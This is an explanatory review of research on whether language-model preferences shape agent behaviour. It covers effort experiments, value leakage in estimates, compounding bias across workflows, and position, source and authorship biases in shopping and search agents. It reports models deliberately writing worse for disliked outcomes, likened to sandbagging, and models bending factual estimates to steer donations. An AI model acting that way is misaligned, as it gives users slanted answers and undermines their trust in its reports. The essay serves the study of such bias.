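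Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, distinguish whether a signal is available (a probe can read it from the activations), whether the model recruits it (choices follow the signal even where it departs from the true value), and whether the choice is susceptible to it (strengthening the signal moves the choice). They tested four models on 144 simple two-player games, using as the signal how strongly the payoffs favoured one move. The signal was available in all four models. Two of them were versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, one before assistant training and one after. These two made almost identical choices, but only the trained version reliably recruited the signal. It was about five percentage points more likely to choose the expected move for each standard deviation increase in signal strength. The result shows why one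 can't infer the cause of a choice from the choice itself, or even from a probe that predicts it, though payoffs in a game are not the same as preferences among papers.

In these terms, Gilg and colleagues have strong evidence of availability in two models and of susceptibility in one.

### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) changed the outcome that depended on a model's work, without modifying its network. They reasoned that if a model really prefers one outcome to another, it should work harder when good work leads to the one it prefers.

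The researchers tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. First they had each model choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to its choices. Some outcomes were lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species, and others were government policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%, so by the usual standard the models' preferences were coherent.

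Each model then entered a writing competition. The tasks were to write a persuasive essay, summarize a project for a grant application, analyze a technical failure, and translate a passage from Chinese. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as a conservation project that would save 60 giant pandas. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

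The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), where 50% would mean that the outcome made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman also looked at each of the 28 combinations of model and task separately, and the preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of them.

A null result is only informative if the experiment could have detected an effect. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran the same competition with other changes to the prompt:

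| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models clearly wrote better when told to, and the judges could tell. The upper end of the interval for the effect of a preferred outcome is 3.6 points above chance, less than a seventh of the effect of a direct appeal. Essay length showed a similar difference, with an appeal for effort adding about 17 words and a preferred outcome adding 0.3.

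Zhou and Ackerman checked whether they had missed a real effect. A larger gap between the two utilities did not bring more wins, which suggests that the problem was not that the outcomes were too unattractive. The models also seemed to have room to improve, because their entries for preferred outcomes were no better than ordinary entries, which had easily lost to those written after an appeal for effort. Letting the models reason before writing, which the researchers tried on the essays, did not help either.

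In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a shorter account of the experiment, Ackerman responds to a reader who suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. He says that harmful outcomes did change the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' reasoning traces seldom showed suspicion. The first point also addresses the worry that the models might have disregarded the sponsor because the prompt told them to focus solely on the topic, since they evidently did not disregard a harmful sponsor.

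The experiment's results for harmful outcomes look most like the effect of a preference. These outcomes included research on weapons to harm particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write, and the researchers removed those refusals before comparing quality. The remaining entries were worse than entries with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman liken this to sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a task. The drop in quality would be a sign of agency by Kenton and colleagues' definition, since the quality of the work changed with what the work would bring about. But a sentence about biological weapons may worsen the writing even when the work doesn't affect the outcome. Researchers could test this by keeping the sentence in the prompt and adding that the funding doesn't depend on who wins.

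Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, rather than causes from each model's own ranking. So a trained aversion to harm seems to affect the work, but a high place in a fitted ranking does not. There is one hint that the two overlap. Ackerman reports that preferred outcomes won more often when the gaps in utility were largest, but only for policies, and apparently because models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low.

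### Preferences in advice and in performance

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied several kinds of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five leading models, which they do not name, choose between every possible pair from a list of 72 entities a person might donate to. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. In every model, the direct ranking and the ranking from the paired choices correlated at 0.91 or more.

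When asked in separate conversations which of two entities a user should donate to, the models gave advice that closely matched their own preferences, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences.

These are the highest correlations in the literature discussed here, and perhaps the least surprising. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a model that answers both from the same impression of a charity will give matching answers. The researchers also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, because the models otherwise refused too often, and they acknowledge that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. Still, the user asked for advice and got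 the model's preference, which is the result that matters for a choice point.

When prompts omitted the phrases that the researchers had used to prevent refusals, all five models refused more often if the question involved entities they preferred less. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. These correlations could have a common cause. For example, a organisation's political contentiousness could both lower its rank and lead to refusals. Slama and colleagues state that their correlational results do not establish causation, and they suggest using steering to test for it.

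The effects on performance were much weaker. The researchers gave the models yes/no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred. One of them scored 88.9% for the least preferred entities and 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no reliable difference.

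Finally, the models worked as agents with web search and programming tools on 53 general research tasks and 16 cybersecurity puzzles. Each model did them for the five entities it liked most and the five it liked least, and preference made no detectable difference. The researchers warn that the test was too small to detect a slight effect. Ackerman found that even a strong appeal for effort did not improve models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because models already do their best on them. If the same is true of research tasks and security puzzles, even a strong preference could not have raised the scores.

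### Effort and choice

Together, the experiments give good evidence that a preferred outcome does not act as a reward that makes a model try harder, or that the effect is very small, at least in the models and writing tasks Zhou and Ackerman tested. The battery scientist therefore has little reason to think her agent will write a careless summary because a laboratory paper's success would benefit a country the agent ranks low.

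Zhou and Ackerman conclude more broadly that "seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern". This doesn't follow for the scientist's shortlist. Their competition assigned the topic and outcome of each entry, so a preference could change only its quality. An agent filling a shortlist can put the same effort into every paper and still list more simulations. An experiment that assigns the options cannot detect a preference's effect on which ones an agent selects.

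The preferences also differ in kind. Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked events in the wider world, such as the rescue of pandas, which a piece of writing could bring about only through a sponsor. A preference for simulation papers is about the material the agent is handling. Gilg and colleagues' tasks are closer to this second kind, and in their study steering did change what the model picked.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support for separating effort from choice. They too attached a consequence to a model's work, but one that the model could bring about by choosing its answer. A user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that an estimate above a certain threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. A second prompt swapped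 the causes. Since the number of spots doesn't depend on who gets the money, the two sets of estimates should agree. Instead, most models' estimates shifted in the direction that favored the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate stayed below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started from about 54 million spots and revised its assumptions until it arrived at 36 million.

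This is nearly an ideal comparison, because only one detail of the prompt changes. But good and bad causes are more like Zhou and Ackerman's harmful outcomes than like the upper and lower thirds of a model's ranking, so the two studies differ in more than whether the model had a choice. Another of Betley and colleagues' tests comes closer. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, and in a separate conversation asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user who couldn't decide. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activities they liked, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to choose randomly. Picking at random takes almost no effort, and the user hadn't asked the models to use their own preferences.

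Betley and colleagues also report a result that goes against the null finding on effort. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Perhaps this is because the models favoured the transfer itself, whereas an essay about bicycle lanes has nothing to do with pandas. The null result from writing tasks therefore may not hold for agents that act on the world directly.

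Measured preferences also don't always predict choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then used those estimates to predict what the models would do in the final round of several games. Final-round decisions aren't complicated by later moves, so preferences should affect them directly. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model obtained for itself. A tester who wants to know what the battery scientist's agent will do with 60 papers should therefore run it on 60 papers instead of relying on a questionnaire.

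### Following a change through several agents

The scientist's workflow might use separate agents to search, shortlist, summarise and plan. If she knew that the shortlisting agent favoured simulations, she would still need to find out whether the plan depends on the shortlist.

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) measures such dependence by altering one agent's output and tracking what changes as a result. The researchers first run the workflow on a typical request and record each agent's output. A language model then rewrites one agent's output to be as different as possible from the original while still being a valid response to that agent's input. The rest of the workflow runs on the altered version. The researchers repeat this for each agent in turn.

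To compare texts, they convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compute how far apart two lists are. The score for a change of output is:

OC = FOC − AF × AOC

FOC is the change in the workflow's final output, and AOC is the change the researchers made to the agent's own output. AF is the share of agents that had not finished when the researchers made the change, including the altered one. If they alter the second of four agents, AF is 3/4. The score is FOC − AF × AOC, which adjusts for the fact that bigger alterations naturally have bigger effects. If the researchers change that agent's shortlist by 0.4 and the final plan changes by 0.5, the score is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the plan changes by only 0.2, the score is −0.1, which means the later agents mostly absorbed the alteration.

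In some workflows, an altered output also changes which agents run next. Giloni and colleagues count the agents that were added, dropped or moved, and combine that count with OC in a weighted sum. If an agent runs more than once, they keep its highest score.

They tested CAIR on 30 workflows they had generated for the test. They compared its rankings with those of a simpler statistical model, which they had trained on recorded runs to predict the final output. Across all workflows, the two methods agreed on the most influential agent 76% of the time. For workflows in which each agent passes its work to the next, as in the scientist's case, they agreed only 35% of the time. In those workflows, a measure based only on the diagram of connections agreed with the statistical model 48% of the time, although CAIR matched it better on the top two agents. The statistical model's ranking is itself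 an estimate, so these figures measure agreement between methods, not accuracy.

The method is one way to look for the critical points described in *Cyborgism*. An agent's step may be a critical point if replacing its output with another valid one changes the result. If the score for the shortlist is close to zero, the scientist can worry less about the shortlisting agent's preferences.

A high score, however, doesn't show that a preference had any influence. An agent with no preferences can get a high score because all the later steps rely on its work. The altered output also differs from the original in every way the rewriting model could make it differ, including facts, level of detail and wording. The score therefore measures how much the plan would change under the most different valid shortlist, while an agent with the opposite preference might have produced a list that differs by only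 three or four papers. The measure of distance is also crude for this purpose, because it can be large when one of two plans for the same experiment is longer and small when the plans differ only in whether to simulate or to measure.

To isolate the preference, the scientist could swap some of the simulation papers for laboratory papers of equal quality and leave the rest of the shortlist unchanged. She would swap roughly as many papers as would differ if the agent had a different preference. She would then run the summary and the plan many times on each version, because the plan can change between runs on the same shortlist. If 70% of plans from the original list included a simulation and 50% of plans from the swapped list did, the 20-point difference would be the influence of the preference at that step, assuming she guessed correctly which papers an agent with the other preference would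 have listed.

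## How small choices add up across a workflow

Most choices in a workflow can't change the final plan as much as a shortlist can. But in *Cyborgism*'s account, preferences are powerful because they make many small pushes in one direction. How much these pushes add up depends on how many choices there are and what happens between them.

### Where the agent chooses

The battery scientist's agent meets at least five kinds of choice point:

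- **What to search for.** "Ion transport model" and "low-temperature cycling test" are both sensible search terms for her question, but they find different papers.
- **What to leave out.** Most of the good papers have to go, because the list has only 15 places.
- **The order of the options.** A reader short of time may get no further than the first five.
- **The framing of a summary.** The agent can write that a simulation predicts fast charging at −20 °C or that no laboratory has confirmed it, and both may be true.
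- **When to stop.** The agent can end the search or try another database. If it tends to stop once the results suit its preference, the stopping point adds to the lean.

The scientist can reorder a list or ask for a plainer summary, but no later step can pick a paper that the search never found.

### Ten thousand slight preferences

As an illustration, suppose that two options are equally good at every choice point and the agent takes its favourite 55% of the time. On the Elo scale this is a preference of only about 35 points. Count each favourite as +1 and each alternative as −1. A choice then adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 on average, and after n choices:

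expected lean = 0.1 × n

standard deviation = 2 × √(n × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ √n

| Choices | Expected lean | Standard deviation | Lean in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 10 | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 100 | about 10 |

After 100 choices, the alternatives are still ahead by chance in about 13% of runs, but after 10,000 they practically never are. Agents can make that many decisions. Figures Mint reported for Anthropic's internal platform in August 2026 come to more than 30,000 a month for each agent running at any one time, though presumably few of those were choices between equally good options.

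Favoured options make up 55% of the choices throughout, but as the choices accumulate, it becomes more certain which side will come out ahead. A lead of 1,000 is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, unless later work builds on the earlier choices. The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, the lean is constant and nobody corrects it.

Correction helps most when it responds to the accumulated lean. If the scientist remakes half the choices herself, with no preference either way, the expected lean after 10,000 choices falls only to 500. But if she undoes 1% of the accumulated lean after every choice, the expected lean never rises above 10, because at that level she removes as much as the agent adds. She would need a running total to do this, and a lean this slight takes many observations to notice.

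A second agent with the opposite preference could do some of this for her. If it makes half of the choices and takes the laboratory option 55% of the time, the expected total is zero. If it does so only 53% of the time, the first agent's preferred option still leads by 200 choices. The two agents also have to work on comparable steps, because an agent that favours laboratory work when writing summaries cannot restore a paper that the search missed.

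Feedback can enlarge a small lean. Suppose the expected value of each choice is 0.1 plus half the average of all earlier choices, because the agent reads its own previous work. The long-run lean then doubles to 0.2 per choice (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2), and the expected total after 10,000 choices is almost 2,000. Feedback also increases random variation. Even for an agent with no preference, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 100 to about 313, so chance in the early choices can push a workflow well to one side.

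In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how text changes as it passes through a chain of language models. A model was told to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue a text written by a person, then passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, for 50 rounds. The researchers measured each version's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Later versions often differed significantly from the first round's output, so a test of single outputs would have missed the change. The researchers also found attractors, which are values towards which texts with different starting points converge. This convergence was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended.

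The models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are old, and toxicity is different from a preference for some papers over others. Still, open-ended instructions leave a model more choices, so it makes sense that its tendencies show more clearly there. Another difference is that a text changes little once it reaches an attractor, whereas the total in the illustration grows for as long as the agent works.

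Independence may fail in another way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

They then calculated the share of error that comes from variance. If the target in the illustration is a balanced total, this share is about 50% after 100 choices (99 of 199) and 1% after 10,000. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite trend in real models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, so task difficulty can't fully explain the trend.

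Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. One odd early step can change all the steps that follow, so a long run is probably less regular than the steady growth from one standard deviation to ten implies. But bias isn't necessarily smaller when variance makes up a larger share of the error. They also mostly measured errors on tasks with a right answer, and there isn't one when choosing between two good papers.

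### What a shortlist leaves out

A lean can also matter after very few choices if each one removes options. For a second illustration, let an agent shortlist 3 of 20 equally good papers, 10 from a simulation school and 10 from a laboratory school. It draws them one at a time. A neutral agent leaves out the laboratory school with probability:

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 = 10.5%

Now make each remaining simulation paper three times as likely as each remaining laboratory paper at every draw. The simulation papers start with a combined weight of 30 against 10, and each one drawn takes away 3:

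30/40 × 27/37 × 24/34 = 38.6%

This preference is about 190 Elo points, well below the 600-point gaps that Wang and colleagues measured between kinds of question. Only tests on real tasks can show whether agents favour papers this strongly.

The scientist then chooses among the three, and the agent never overrules her. If she has no preference, she picks a simulation paper about 74% of the time. Even if she takes a laboratory paper whenever the list has one, she ends up with a simulation paper in 38.6% of cases.

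Again, the agent's preference is constant, and neither the agent nor the scientist corrects the list. An instruction to include both schools would end the omissions. If the same agent made a second, independent list, the chance that both lists omit laboratory work would fall to about 15%. It would fall to about 0.5% if the second list came from an agent with the opposite preference. Feedback could make omissions more likely, because if the next search follows the references in three simulation papers, the next 20 candidates may no longer include 10 from each school.

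Political scientists call this kind of power agenda-setting. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an agency that proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the agency doesn't control. The agency wants the largest budget that a majority will accept.

A voter who wants to spend 100, and dislikes spending too much and too little equally, will accept up to 120 if the fallback is 80. If the fallback is zero, she will accept up to 200, since that is no worse for her than having no service at all. Because the agency gains from a bad fallback, Romer and Rosenthal conclude that, paradoxically, most voters may be better off if the agency can levy some tax without asking them.

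If the scientist rejects the list, she can search again or read all the candidates herself. With 20 papers this takes a day or two, so she can reject a poor list. With 300 and a deadline, she may accept a list far from the one she would have made. The agency's power also depends on its monopoly over proposals, which a second list from another source would end.

The comparison is imperfect because Romer and Rosenthal's agency knows what voters want and demands as much as it can get, while an AI agent with a mere tendency does neither. Their model therefore shows how far the agent could shift the outcome, but not how far it does. The scientist is worse off than the voters in one respect, because they can see the size of the budget and she doesn't know what the list omitted. The 1978 model also covers only one vote, though Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) covers a setter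 who exploits a sequence of elections.

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) began with a flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. The researchers were members with preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. The researchers concluded that controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but they could not yet define the limits of those circumstances.

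A shortlist can nevertheless improve a decision. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) modelled an algorithm that shows a person its top k of n items. The algorithm and the person both rank the items with random errors. If their errors are independent, some list length from 2 to n − 1 makes them more likely to find the best item together than either is alone, even when they are equally accurate.

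This benefit disappears if the person anchors on the order in which the algorithm presents the items. Donahue and colleagues represent anchoring with a weight w between 0 and 1. The person is more likely to arrive at a ranking when this distance is small:

distance = (1 − w) × distance from the true order + w × distance from the algorithm's order

In the main model, collaboration always made the result worse when there was anchoring. The scientist could reduce this risk by having a program shuffle the shortlist before she reads it. But shuffling can't restore the missing school. The model also assumes that the algorithm's errors are random and don't reflect a preference.

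### Many users of one model

When many people use the same agent, its lean persists across the whole field. Individual people's quirks often average out because they differ from person to person, but the agent's lean is the same for every user. If 10,000 people each hand one choice between two options to an agent that picks the same option 55% of the time, the expected split is 5,500 to 4,500. That gap of 1,000 is the same as if one person had handed over all 10,000 choices.

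The shortlists work the same way. If 1,000 laboratories use neutral agents, about 105 lists omit laboratory work and about 105 omit simulation, so neither school is disadvantaged overall. With the leaning agent, about 386 lists omit laboratory work and only 12 omit simulation. Hägele and colleagues found this limit of averaging when they combined repeated answers from o4-mini. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

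Using models from different companies helps only if their biases differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs. If all three models err by similar amounts, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2 × 0.77)/3, or about 85%, of one model's error variance, compared with 33% if their errors were independent.

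The correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro found no detectable influence of the models on human forecasts, but his test could easily have missed a small one. It also used forecasts made soon after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have relied on it.

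The clearest field evidence comes from how programmers choose a seed, a number that makes random steps repeatable. Usually any number will do. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. By May 2026, 91.9% of programs that set a seed used the number 42, up from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared. Among the same contestant's submissions to the same competition, those that looked more AI-written were also more likely to use 42. The number was already a joke among programmers, so AI tools seem to have spread a human habit.

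Programs also became more alike in wording and structure, but Burtch found no overall convergence in how contestants approached the problems. He infers that the choices people make themselves stay diverse, while those they delegate converge on the model's defaults. If so, the diversity of approaches on Kaggle is only partly reassuring, because a scientist who asks an agent to propose the next experiment also delegates the approach. Competitions also reward contestants for differing from their rivals, while ordinary work often doesn't.

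Giving each user a personal agent may not restore much variety. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people build agents to represent their preferences about household energy. Most came to feel that their agents represented them well, yet the agents' answers were much more alike than the people's own. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that working on an agent can raise a user's trust in it without removing its similarities to other users' agents.

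Researchers disagree about how bad such uniformity is. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off, even if it beats every alternative each user has, because the errors coincide. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a single system can combine many different algorithms and do at least as well as the mixture it replaces. This is a fair objection to treating one system as bad in itself, but it holds only if the combined algorithms differ, and a thousand runs of the scientist's agent all lean the same way.

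### Habits and goals

The agent has no goal in either example. It makes each choice without considering the others or what the scientist will do with her list.

A goal makes a difference because some choices matter more than others. Suppose only 5 of 100 choices affect the plan, and the agent produces a simulation plan if it chooses simulation in at least three of them. An agent that habitually chooses simulation 55% of the time will produce a simulation plan 59% of the time. An agent that has the goal of producing a simulation plan, and can identify those five choices, can choose simulation in all five and in 52.6% of the other 95. It will then produce a simulation plan every time, with the same expected lean of 10.

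Reversing some of the critical choices might distinguish these agents where counting choices would not, because only the second agent would have a reason to respond.

Pursuing a goal in this way requires consistency over many steps, and Hägele and colleagues found that models became less consistent as they took more actions. They expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their findings come from 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones. The findings are also less reassuring about habits, because an agent can lose track of its plan entirely and still favour simulation the next time it has to choose.

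## What agents have been found to favour in real tasks

Those examples used invented preference strengths. Since 2025, researchers have measured what agents favour when they shop, book hotels, pick papers, extend mathematical proofs and do office work.

As in the laboratory tests, an agent may choose consistently because it lacks skill rather than because it has a preference. In real tasks, it may also lack information and guess. Most of these studies only partly measured whether the choice leaves the user worse off, which is a separate question.

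### The top of the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shoppers in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The prompt asked only for one good product for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 pages with the products in random positions. They also randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" to separate the effect of each.

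Their analysis extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to eight. Each product has a score U, which adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price and other features:

P(product j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and being in the second column rather than the fourth added 0.557. If all eight products were otherwise identical, the one at the bottom right would have a weight of e^0 = 1 out of a total of about 22, so the model would pick it 4.5% of the time. The product in the second column of the top row would have a weight of e^(1.224 + 0.557), or about 5.9, and the model would pick it 27% of the time.

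Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also leaned towards the first column, and Gemini towards the third and fourth. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving an item from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. They also had position biases when given a plain text list, so difficulty reading the image of the page can't be the whole cause. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top, so a user who had learned to correct for the old bias would have made the new one worse.

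Position bias doesn't depend on what the options are, so it isn't the kind of preference behind the concern about workflows. Labels have an effect closer to a preference. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. The agents may have used the shop's recommendation as evidence of quality, since the page contained little other information. When prompted to ignore position and prioritise price, they gave the recommendation less weight.

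It's hard to say whether shoppers lost anything, because no single stapler is right for someone who has stated no preferences. Allouah and colleagues therefore also tested products that were identical except for their price or rating. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest product about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product 28.7% of the time when its rating was 0.1 higher. In those cases, the shopper was slightly worse off. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes. The study didn't compare the agents with people, who also favour whatever comes first.

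*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a newer audit, suggests that position may matter much less to agents that are sensitive to price. Agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other cues were weak. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for price-sensitive models, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored price. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison with the doubling that Allouah and colleagues found. But a bias worth 3% of the price would mostly break ties, which fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that position matters most between equal options.

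### The website an item comes from

In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The study used 4,822 requests, just over half of them for papers. For each request, an agent wrote a query, read up to ten results and selected one or more. Each result had a title, some text and a web address.

An agent with no preference between hotel sites will still pick more hotels from the site with better hotels. To control for this, the researchers had another language model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The model's judgements agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another. The researchers then paired results that came from different sites but met exactly the same requirements. They showed the agent each list in every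 rotation, so that each result appeared once in each position, and compared paired results only when they were in the same position.

Sometimes an agent selects both results in a pair, or neither. To allow for such ties, Song and colleagues used an extended Bradley–Terry model. If two sources have ratings β₁ and β₂, the probabilities that the agent selects only the first, selects only the second, or treats them alike are in this proportion:

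e^β₁ : e^β₂ : ν × e^((β₁ + β₂)/2)

The number ν is larger when ties are more common. The average source has a rating of 0, and a source's preference score is its expected lead over that average source:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

For example, when β = 0.5 and ν = 1, τ is about 0.16, so the agent selects the source's results about 16 percentage points more often than the average source's.

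All 12 models favoured some sources and avoided others in every domain, and they largely agreed on which. Among the four most common sources in each domain, the median score was 15 points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. Every model favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, which is also a general retailer. In searches for papers, the most common source scored between 16 and 34 points with every model.

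A preference like this could fill the battery scientist's shortlist with simulations even if her agent had no preference for simulation, as long as simulation papers were more common on a site the agent favours. She would not discover the problem by asking the agent to compare a simulation and an experiment from the same site.

Song and colleagues also examined pairs in which one result met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected just one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent selected the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). The figure was 2% when the sources were swapped and 19% when both were neutral.

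The researchers used the same runs to classify sources as favoured, which makes this comparison slightly circular. If a site's results have clearer text, agents will tend to choose them, the site will count as favoured, and agents will also choose its results over better ones. A second experiment avoids this problem and shows that the source's name affects the choice by itself. The researchers swapped the sources in matched pairs of results without changing the titles or text. Depending on the model, agents chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a favoured source. The difference was 9 to 21 points for papers and 2.5 to 24 for hotels.

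Agents may learn to prefer a source from examples in which it usually has the better item. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shop names, and rewarded them only for choosing the product that better met the request. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it had the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose it 24.5% to 28.5% of the time. The same method also reduced an existing preference for Amazon, which the models chose over other shops 54% to 63% of the time before training and about 50% of the time after training on balanced pairs. Commercial models may have acquired their source preferences in another way.

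Missing information explains part of the effect. When a product's text gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by writing that it usually has low prices. Song and colleagues tested remedies for this on five models, which at first chose the favoured shop between 69% and 96% of the time:

- **Adding the same suitable price to both products** lowered these rates by 3 to 28 points. The effect was largest in two small models. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop 89% and 94% of the time.
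- **Telling the agent that the source has no relation to the price** changed the rates by no more than 1.3 points.
- **Telling the agent that the avoided shop is usually cheap** lowered them by 7.4 to 22.5 points. Four of the five models still chose the favoured shop about three-quarters of the time or more.

To use the instruction that worked, a user has to know which shop the agent avoids, and the claim about that shop may be false. The instruction also replaces one guess with another, which is a poor way to get a fair comparison. Adding the missing price is better, but users often can't do that either.

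This is the best evidence here of a revealed preference in an agent's ordinary role, because the preference depends on a feature of the option and persists across thousands of requests. The 68% figure may overstate the harm to users. The judge saw only the text of each search result, so a hotel marked as lacking parking may have it but not mention it. An agent that trusts a reputable site to fill such gaps will sometimes be right. But when the other hotel says it has parking, a user who needs parking would presumably want that one.

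### Text that a model wrote

Search results also contain prose, which models increasingly write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether model authorship affects an agent's choice. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five models wrote their own versions, then chose between the human and model version of each item, seeing each pair in both orders. For papers, the models had to recommend one of the two for a literature review, which is close to what the battery scientist asks of her agent.

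The models usually chose the item with the model-written text. To find out whether that text was simply better, the researchers also showed pairs to human research assistants, who didn't know who had written what. The table gives the share of choices that went to text by GPT-4:

| Item | Human raters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

With text by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was smaller for products (29% against 66%) and papers (49% against 60%), and absent for films.

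The human comparison is the weak part of the study. It involved only 13 people, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The raters could say they had no preference, whereas the models had to recommend one item, so the percentages may not be fully comparable. Human raters can also miss real differences in quality. A model that wrote an abstract had read the rest of the paper, so its version may have contained more of what a literature review needs. These problems could explain much of the gap for papers, but the gap for products is too large for them to explain easily.

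The result could mean that each model likes its own writing, or that all of them like the same kind of writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated these possibilities by analysing the same data again. He described the share of choices that went to text by model i when model j was choosing as:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here μ is the overall level, a_i is the general appeal of model i's writing, b_j is model j's general preference for model-written text, and e_ij is noise. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own text. Across 21,828 valid trials, the estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The trials would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.

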